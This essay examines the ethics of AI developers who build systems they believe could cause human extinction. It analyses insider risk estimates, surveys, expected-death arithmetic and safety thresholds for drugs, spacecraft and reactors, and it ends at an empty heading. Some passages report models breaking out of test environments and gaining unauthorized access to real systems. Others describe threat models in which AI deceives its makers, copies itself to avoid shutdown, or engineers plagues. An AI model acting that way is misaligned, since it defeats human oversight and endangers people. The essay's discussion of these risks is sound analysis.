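# Developing technologies that may cause mass death: how the moral comparisons work and whether they justify a ban or a halt

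## The accusation against the developers, and what is needed to judge it

Several prominent developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say that their technology could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, and most of them continue to build it. Whether anyone may do that is a question in the ethics of risk, the part of moral philosophy about when one person may expose others to a chance of harm. Legislators face the same question when they decide whether to forbid the work, halt it for a time or attach conditions to it. Governments and scientists have faced similar questions about nuclear weapons and research on dangerous microbes. With AI, much of the alarm comes from people inside the companies, who often give a probability.

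The dispute reached a wide public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, "and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A few days later Coxon told the BBC that there is "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity if development does not slow soon, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

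Researchers had left AI companies in protest before, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him giving the figure as his own view ("I personally think"). He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as the British radio station Gaydio reported, and that his worry was AI building a smarter version of itself. His figure is therefore a guess about systems that do not exist yet, and there are good reasons to doubt how much anyone can learn from such a guess.

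Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on the oversight of AI, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. His remark about seniority seems to be one insider's impression of colleagues, but if it is accurate, it makes the accusation more serious, because senior staff are the people with some power to stop.

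### Why developers think AI could kill people

The fear is about future AI systems, not today's chatbots. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the judgement that current systems cannot make humanity lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Developers then see two broad routes to catastrophe. People could use a very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, or the AI itself could pursue aims that its makers never intended. The second is possible because companies train their models instead of writing out the goals line by line, and nobody has a reliable way of checking or fixing what the training produces; Marks spoke only of "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A system with wrong aims is only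 a nuisance while its abilities are modest, but researchers fear such a system after recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces a more capable AI, and so on, faster than people can follow.

Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* describes how the believers think this could happen. An AI could release one or more engineered plagues, using automated laboratories or scientists it had tricked. It could start a nuclear war through the military systems that governments are already building AI into. It would not have to hate people to kill them. They might stand in the way of some goal, or die as a side effect, like ants under a new road. Goedecke argues that people might fail to turn it off, because a system clever enough to design the plague is also clever enough to pretend it is curing cancer, or to copy itself to a datacentre where nobody will turn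 it off.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. This is decent evidence that models will do harmful things nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that they will cause extinction, which would also require them to improve themselves and defeat people trying to stop them. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts both of those steps. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the incidents involved a narrow type of system: agents built on language models, equipped with hacking tools, stripped of safeguards and left to run for days without supervision. He does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent on their own.

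### The argument that they must stop

Newport is nonetheless among the angriest critics. In his telling, employees of an American company have announced that they are building a weapon of mass destruction, that they probably cannot avoid setting it off by accident, and that they have no interest in stopping. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the accusation in its title. In its summary of the article, the magazine argues more broadly that AI risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not extinction is among them, and that private companies should not have such power over the human future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) supplied the comparison that many readers had in mind, in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance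 of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe. Almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

Written out as an argument, the accusation has four premises and a conclusion, and each of them needs its own test.

1. *The makers believe that the chance of catastrophe is large.* The next step is to ask how to read a stated probability like Hubinger's.
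2. *Society allows no other product at such odds.* Testing this means finding the acceptable-risk threshold (the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person or rule would still let development go on) for drugs, aircraft and reactors. It also means looking at nuclear weapons, which governments built and kept in full knowledge of what they could do.
3. *The people who bear the risk have not agreed to it.* This turns on whether anyone may expose others to such a risk without their consent, and on what consent could even mean when the others are everyone alive.
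4. *Neither the benefits nor the competition excuses it.* One later step asks how much risk the benefits could justify. Another, on the responsibility of developers, takes up the replaceability argument, the claim that refusing to build changes little, or makes things worse, because someone else would build instead.
5. *So development must stop.* Even if all four premises hold, this needs support from the record of earlier halts to research, and a choice between a ban, a pause and conditions.

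The belief in the first premise can support the accusation in two ways. First, it can be evidence of the danger, since the makers have seen systems that the public has not, and if they are frightened, the danger is probably real. Second, the belief can be what makes the conduct wrong. Recklessness is knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk with others' safety, so someone who aims a gun at a stranger, thinks it may well be loaded and pulls the trigger has acted recklessly even if the chamber is empty. On this second reading, the charge against the company would stand even if Hubinger's figure were wildly wrong.

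The two readings of the accusation have different consequences. If the danger is real, every developer has to stop, including those who have never given an estimate of the risk. If the fault lies in building a technology while believing it is dangerous, then a company whose staff sincerely think the risk is zero has done nothing wrong, and the easiest way to become innocent is to stop thinking about the danger. It would be strange for a law to reward that. We may learn a good deal about Anthropic's staff from the charge of recklessness, but justifying a general halt requires evidence that the danger is real.

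Some critics reject the first premise. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment, and that the talk distracts from damage AI is already doing. The timing gives this some support, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. But Goedecke points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founding figure of the AI safety movement, was already publishing papers by 2008 on how superintelligent AI could destroy all human life, when nobody had anything to sell. A sales motive also does not easily explain why a senior researcher would tell prospective investors that the company has no plan for its central technical problem. The insiders' belief is probably sincere, though it may also be good for business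 and could still be false.

### Counting deaths and lives

Judging this requires a few terms that the public argument often confuses. Mass harm means the death of a large part of humanity. Extinction, the death of everyone, is the most extreme case. Hubinger's 10% figure was for extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure of 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction.

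A stated probability is a person's reported degree of belief that a catastrophe will happen. AI researchers call theirs "p(doom)". An airline's accident rate can be calculated by counting past flights and crashes, but p(doom) can't be calculated this way because no superintelligence has existed yet.

Expected deaths are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people who would die in it. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction comes to

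0.10 × 8.2 billion = 820 million expected deaths.

The figure of 820 million deaths is an average over two outcomes, one in which everyone dies and one in which extinction does not happen, and nobody predicts that exact toll. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a slightly fuller formula from risk analysis, in which risk is hazard (the probability of the event) times exposure (the value of what stands in its path) times vulnerability (how badly the event would damage it). Vulnerability is 1 for extinction but would be 0.1 for a disaster that killed one person in ten, so the same 10% hazard would give 82 million expected deaths.

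The arithmetic helps the critics because even if Hubinger's figure were cut a hundredfold, to 0.1%, there would still be 8.2 million expected deaths, roughly the population of New York City. But it should also make them a little uneasy, because multiplying any probability, even one that is more or less made up, by the number of people alive gives a result that looks like an emergency. Expected deaths alone therefore cannot support the critics' argument.

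Many philosophers think they also leave something out. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse according to how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is then terrible chiefly because about eight billion people would lose their lives, and a disaster that killed 99% of them would be nearly as bad. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who would exist only if humanity survives also count. The survival of the last 1% then matters enormously, because those 82 million people could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Benthall describes the exposure in impersonal terms, as all the human life that would otherwise take place before the sun burns out.

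Benthall also finds Marks's phrase "or similarly bad outcomes" grimly funny, and asks which outcomes those would be. A person-affecting thinker can name several, such as a war that kills nearly everyone, while someone who holds the impersonal view will find few besides a permanent collapse or permanent subjection to machines. Goedecke sees little point in the distinction, since anyone who expected AI to wipe out 99% of humanity would favour the same policies as someone who expected 100%. That seems right for deciding whether to act at all, but the two views disagree about how large a benefit could make up for a given chance of extinction.

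The developers are also accused of risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still imposed a risk on everyone along the road, and most people think that was wrong at the time. Coxon's phrase about gambling with our lives is a complaint of this sort. It concerns what the companies are doing now, so it would still apply if nobody were harmed in the end. Informed consent would answer the complaint. A person gives it by agreeing to a risk that they understand and are free to refuse, as a test pilot can, but nobody has asked the rest of the world's eight billion people for theirs.

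### What "stop" could mean

A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. A moratorium, or pause, is a halt that ends at a set date or when stated conditions are met. A condition lets the work continue as long as the developer meets some requirement, such as passing an outside safety test before each release. The same safety test might appear in both a pause and a condition, but until someone passes it, a pause stops all the work, while a condition stops only the step that requires the test. People who favour any of the three may appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow restraint when serious harm is possible but not yet proved.

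The critics of September 2026 were asking for different things. *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders promising a bill to "ban superintelligence and pause AI development", which combines a permanent rule for one technology with a temporary rule for a much larger field. *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) reports that Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do, a moratorium in the sense above. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for the means to slow automated AI development deliberately, to be built before anyone decides to use them. Newport wants the companies to stop work on unsupervised agents with dangerous tools, and thinks they could do it today with almost no loss of revenue. If he is right about the cost,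 a fairly modest argument would be enough to justify his proposal, while a halt to AI development as a whole would need a far stronger one.

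## How to read a stated probability of catastrophe

In a post that Newport quotes, Hubinger wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He was estimating the probability that AI kills all humans by about 2036. He didn't make the estimate conditional on what governments or other companies do before then, so it presumably averages over futures in which somebody steps in and futures in which nobody does. The estimate also covers AI built by anyone, so the chance that one of Anthropic's own models kills everyone is presumably smaller, though Hubinger didn't say by how much.

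Much of this disappeared within two days. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) told readers on Substack that Anthropic's "lead AI safety researcher just resigned" and had put the chance of extinction at 10%. Coxon had resigned, but it was Hubinger who gave the number, and he kept his job. The mix-up makes the testimony sound stronger than it is, because someone who gives up a salary over a danger seems more believable than someone who still draws one. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, makes the same mistake and moves the deadline forward by about six years, although the summary below it correctly credits Hubinger. The date matters because, at a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years is only about 4% over four.

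Other retellings changed the claim in less obvious ways. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the words "without proper safeguards", which makes an unconditional forecast depend on people being careless. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* presented the warning as what "his company believes". Hubinger wrote "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, but he gave the odds and the date as his own. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) got this right, distinguishing between the two men and keeping the words "more than".

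Other people's figures often concern different events. In 2023 Amodei put the odds of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization as a whole at 10–25%, a remark that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites as a sign of how worried company leaders are. By 2025 he had settled on 25%. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in the week of the resignation, made a conditional prediction instead of giving a number. Axios quotes him as expecting people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", in which case "most people could die". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) criticizes many experts for giving no time frame. It lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's figure as 99.9%, whereas Axios gives it as 99.99%, a tenfold difference in the chance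 of survival.

Two people can also say 10% and disagree about nearly everything. One might put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 50%, the chance that people then lose control of it at 40%, and the chance that everyone dies as a result at 50%:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

Another might think superintelligence unlikely to come so soon but almost certainly lethal if it does:

0.12 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

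Someone who reasons the first way might want to spend heavily on alignment research to lower the 40%, while someone who reasons the second way would probably see little hope except in stopping anyone from building the technology.

The meaning of a figure also depends on whether it covers one product or all of them. The mathematician Häggström warns in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that a risk which looks tolerable for one release adds up over many. If each new model carried a 2% chance of ending humanity, humanity would have a 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, chance of surviving 35 releases. Conversely, if a 10% risk were spread evenly over 50 releases by all companies, each release would carry a risk of about 0.2%. Every company could then truthfully call its latest model 99.8% safe while the industry as a whole ran Hubinger's 10% risk.

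### What surveys and forecasts have found

In the most cited survey, from 2023, AI researchers gave their probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers; the middle 90% of all answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question has no deadline and includes disempowerment, so it covers more than Hubinger's claim, yet the typical researcher gave a lower probability.

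Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question. A separate complaint was that only a handful of people had answered it. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies that the questions went to random subsets of respondents, and that each of the two question types that mentioned extinction went to at least 95% of them. Random assignment makes the smaller groups representative of everyone who took part, but worried researchers may still have been more likely to take part.

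A newer survey defines the event much more clearly. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and respondents answered for two scenarios. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows.

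| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives a 5% chance of a disaster by 2050 that might kill only one person in ten. Hubinger gives more than twice that chance to everyone dying by about 2036. The claim that "experts" see a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade is therefore wrong about most experts. Estimates also depend heavily on how the event is defined. The median expert in the same panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

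Older forecasts show that people disagree about the risk itself as well as about the words used to describe it. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that, in a tournament whose results came out in 2023, the median superforecaster put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 participants who disagreed about the risk. Asked the same question, the worried experts gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a record on extinction, so it's hard to know how much that short-term record should count.

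A stated probability depends at least as much on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the 2023 researchers, and the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an evening event about AI extinction are mostly already worried about it, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

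By contrast, a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers included the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and only about 3% named existential risk. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that figure, along with 11% who named malicious use. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) dates the survey to the summer of 2024. The answers don't measure probability, since a researcher could put extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news. But few people who believed Hubinger's figure would name fake news as their biggest worry, so his view was probably rare among researchers in 2024, though it may well be more common now.

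Asking a chatbot for a second opinion doesn't help much. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks it plausible that the answers average what people have already written.

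### When the argument behind a number is wrong

All the figures so far are guesses, more or less informed. Sometimes an expert has an actual calculation, and it comes out reassuringly tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a result is only the probability of disaster *given that the argument is sound*. The theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have slipped in the arithmetic. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

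P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The expert's calculation supplies P(X|A) and nothing else.

Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The two parts of the sum are

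- sound argument: 0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000000001
- flawed argument: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

The total probability is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the physicist's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Expected deaths rise from about 8 to about 82,000. A more precise calculation would barely change the total, so the physicist would do better to ask a colleague to look for a mistake.

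That result depends heavily on the one-in-a-hundred figure, which is an assumption. If a flawed calculation would leave only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total is about two in a billion and the physicist's reassurance mostly holds. Most wrong safety arguments concern things that were safe anyway, so it is a mistake, though an easy one, to treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of error as a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

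### The atmosphere and the collider

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, faced this problem in practice. They worried that the explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and concluded in their report, LA-602, that ignition was very unlikely, essentially because hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. But in the last sentence, which Häggström quotes, they conceded that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work "highly desirable".

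In terms of the formula, the conclusion is about P(X|A) and the caveat is about P(A). A complex argument has more places for a mistake, and without experiments the physicists could not be sure of the quantities they had put in. They gave no figure for either doubt. The report dates from 1946, after the first test in July 1945, although Häggström tells the story as if the project went ahead in spite of the caveat. The report is therefore better evidence of how sure the physicists felt after the test than of what anyone had read before it. That is hardly more comforting, since they were probably no surer beforehand. The people in charge in 1945 did not know, as physicists now do, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

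The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, raised a similar fear, that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues use its risk estimates as their test case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists published no odds of such a disaster, though one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of a physical theory. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the theory was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the total would be 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times Mangano's figure. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust his figure, but it gives little reason to fear the collider, because a probability of 10⁻¹² still amounts to less than a hundredth of one expected death.

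The collider's safety reviewers also had more than one argument. According to theory, any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. Cosmic rays have also been striking planets and stars at higher energies for billions of years, and those bodies still exist. A mistake in the theory of black holes would not make the astronomical evidence wrong. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the worked example, this would reduce the total probability of catastrophe from one in 100,000 to roughly one in 100 million.

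Advanced AI has no equivalent of the cosmic rays, because no natural process has been producing superintelligences for billions of years without harm, and no developer has a calculation showing that the probability of catastrophe is tiny. Häggström sees an echo of LA-602 in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, and added that more research was needed. GPT-4 turned out to be harmless in that respect. But "probably not yet" is a much weaker assurance than a probability of one in a billion, and a developer can't keep giving that answer about ever more capable models.

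The formula also applies to arguments that the risk is high, but even a large doubt about such an argument often reduces a high estimate only tenfold, whereas a small doubt can make a tiny estimate thousands of times larger. Suppose the case for AI catastrophe would justify a 10% estimate if it were sound, and a sceptic is 90% sure it is unsound and sees no danger if it is. The sceptic should still put the probability at 1%. To get down to one in a million, the sceptic would have to be 99.999% sure that the case is wrong.

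### What the sceptics object to

Some sceptics think nobody should give percentages at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public hears "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science and assumes it is an expert estimate, when nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a track record of predicting one. Even the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports. A researcher at RAND, the American policy institute, explained in Scientific American that the team doubted the value of such forecasts for policy, so it examined how an AI could wipe out humanity.

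Gold is right that 10% is a rough figure, and a range would be more honest. But people often have to act on poor estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the fatal 1986 launch without large statistical trials to support them. It argues that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. It also answers the charge of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses a minuscule chance of an enormous loss to demand almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from minuscule. That reply works only if those claims deserve some weight, and Gold argues that they don't.

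Benthall has a better objection, that the figure comes with no account of how AI would kill people. If AI does so by helping someone design a virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and it is for biologists to judge whether such a virus is possible. The same goes for nuclear war. Benthall finds it odd that the warnings cause alarm about AI and not about weak public health systems, which would matter whoever designed the virus. If the virus is feasible, people might invent it a little later without AI.

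This seems right about expertise. Knowing how to train a language model gives Hubinger little insight into epidemiology, and any honest estimate of 10% has to rest partly on fields in which he is an amateur. It seems less right about timing, because a delay of some years could give vaccine makers the time they need. It would also be reasonable to worry about an AI that raised the odds of several disasters, even if nobody could say which of them would happen.

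Newport thinks the danger lies in a narrow class of unsupervised agents. He adds that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents at work and found no high-severity incident. Hubinger could accept that, since he also calls the risk from present models low. But if Newport is right about where the danger lies, the 10% probability depends mostly on whether a few companies keep building one type of system, and those companies could lower it themselves.

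The science writer Philip Ball considers the numbers beside the point. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he objects that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years and that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best. Yet Ball also mentions that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and that Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC. Both facts are hard to square with the claim that the industry imposed this framing. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere, in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026), suspects more specific motives. Frightened governments might pass rules that rich companies can meet and new competitors can't, and saying that a product could kill everyone makes it sound powerful enough to replace a workforce.

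Both motives are plausible reasons to discount what a company's executives announce, but they are weaker reasons to think the fear is fake. Karanam notes that in the London survey, about the same share of researchers named existential risk in industry as in universities. If people inside the companies privately regarded the danger as a sales pitch, we would expect them to have named it less often than academics did.

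### Whether an unfounded number excuses the developer

Even if the sceptics are right that Hubinger's 10% has no real foundation, developers would still need a good reason to put the risk at a much lower figure, such as one in a million. The collider's physicists could offer arguments for safety that outsiders were able to check. Häggström thinks AI developers should have to do the same, and show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. So far they have not, and several of their own staff say they can't.

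LaBossiere argues that developers who say AI could kill everyone are either lying, right, or sincerely mistaken. If they are right, he thinks it should be uncontroversial that the work must halt. He would also stop developers who are sincerely mistaken, unless the rest of us *know* that they are wrong. He compares them to a neighbour who insists that the project in their house may blow up the street and that they must carry on with it.

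As a general rule this would be far too strict. Many people sincerely believed that the collider might destroy the Earth, and it would have been a mistake to cancel it for that reason. The neighbour's fear counts for more because the neighbour is building the thing and has presumably seen something frightening. So a builder's alarm is a good reason to investigate, and to halt during the investigation if the stakes are high enough, but we can't infer from it what the investigation will find.

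If the stated probability is unfounded, that therefore helps the developers only in part. They can still be accused of recklessness, because that charge concerns what they believe. The claim that *everyone* must stop has one less piece of evidence and must rest on the others, such as the models that broke out of their test environments and the lack of any plan for aligning a superintelligence.

The argument can also rest on lower figures. The median expert in the 2026 panel put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 820 million people by 2030 at 0.08%, assuming slow progress. That comes to at least 656,000 expected deaths, or 8.2 million assuming rapid progress. These estimates too could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but critics who use them would not have to defend Hubinger's guess.

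## Comparing the risk with limits set for drugs, aircraft and reactors

Häggström asks AI developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. United States law already places the same burden on drug companies, which must show that a new drug is safe before selling it. A lack of evidence therefore counts against the company.

### How a drug gets approved

Congress took decades to put the burden of proof on drug makers. Under the first federal drug law, from 1906, the government had to show that a drug's label was false before it could take the drug off the market, and from 1912 it often had to prove intent to defraud as well. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, describes a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The jury decided in his favor even though the government presented the death certificates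 of diabetics who had taken the extract. Then Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a chemical relative of antifreeze, killed 107 people, many of them children. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

That law let a company start selling a drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't act on its application within 60 days. In 1960 a new FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. She refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate, and she kept refusing despite constant pressure from the company. About a year later, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with hands and feet growing directly from their shoulders and hips. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth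 defects worldwide.

The United States didn't escape entirely. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* records that the company had already given thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge, and that 17 babies were born deformed there as a result. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about 20,000 American patients took the drug in what amounted to an unregulated trial. In October 1962 both houses of Congress unanimously passed the law that still shapes drug approval. It required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and to get informed consent from the people in those studies. It also required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency didn't object.

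Kelsey turned down thalidomide because the company hadn't shown it was safe, even though she had no proof that it harmed babies. The requirement that companies show their drugs are safe is probably more useful to the critics than anything else in drug law, including any numerical limit.

Approval also exposes people to a drug in stages. After animal studies, the first phase of trials involves 20 to 100 people, the second up to several hundred, and the third 300 to 3,000. According to FDA's *Step 3*, about 70% of drugs move on after the first phase, 33% after the second and 25–30% after the third, so only 6 or 7% of the drugs that enter trials get through all three. The agency can stop a trial with an order called a clinical hold. The grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk to the volunteers, and an application that doesn't contain enough information to assess the risk.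 FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives the example of a trial in which the researchers plan to dose everybody at the same time with a product that might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

The trials have to be large because rare harms are hard to detect. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance that *n* volunteers all stay well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if none of 3,000 volunteers is harmed, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A drug that killed one patient in 5,000 would more likely than not cause no deaths in such a trial, yet it would kill about 200 of every million people who took it after approval. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approving them. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the agency can withdraw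 approval if later experience shows that a drug is unsafe, and the health secretary can suspend approval immediately if there is an imminent hazard to the public.

### The official limits

Drug regulators have no single death rate above which they refuse a drug. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, says that serious harms at rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are often unacceptable. It adds that doctors accept much more risk for a dying patient than for a healthy person who wants a vaccine against a mild virus. Officials have published figures for spacecraft, reactors and factories.

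NASA's contracts with Boeing and SpaceX for flights to the International Space Station allowed at most a 1-in-270 chance of "loss of crew". *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* defines "loss of crew" as the death or permanent disability of at least one person aboard, and gives the space shuttle's figure as 1 in 90. *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements* explains that the limit covers a whole 210-day mission, including launch and re-entry. NASA found that Boeing met the limit in 2019 and SpaceX in 2020, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

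The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986 and recounts their history in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to either a neighbour's risk of accidental death or the local risk of fatal cancer. About one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, so the limit for accidental death is roughly 1 in 2 million a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets out its limits for industrial risks in general in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

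| Body | What it limits | Limit | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Loss of crew, per 210-day mission | 1 in 270 | Astronauts |
| HSE | A person's risk of death, per year | 1 in 1,000 | Workers |
| HSE | A person's risk of death, per year | 1 in 10,000 | The public |
| HSE | One accident that kills 50 or more, per site per year | 1 in 5,000 | People near a major industrial site |
| NRC | A person's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | People within a mile |
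| NRC | Large release of radioactive material, per reactor per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | People around the plant |

HSE regards a risk to the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Below 1 in a million a year, it usually asks for nothing more. Between these limits, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, as long as whoever creates it assesses it using the best available evidence and reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable.

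HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do far better. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate in British farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was about 1 in 13,000, a thirteenth of the limit for workers. The public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million. So a technology that only just met the British limit would already be unusually dangerous.

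### Lower odds for bigger disasters

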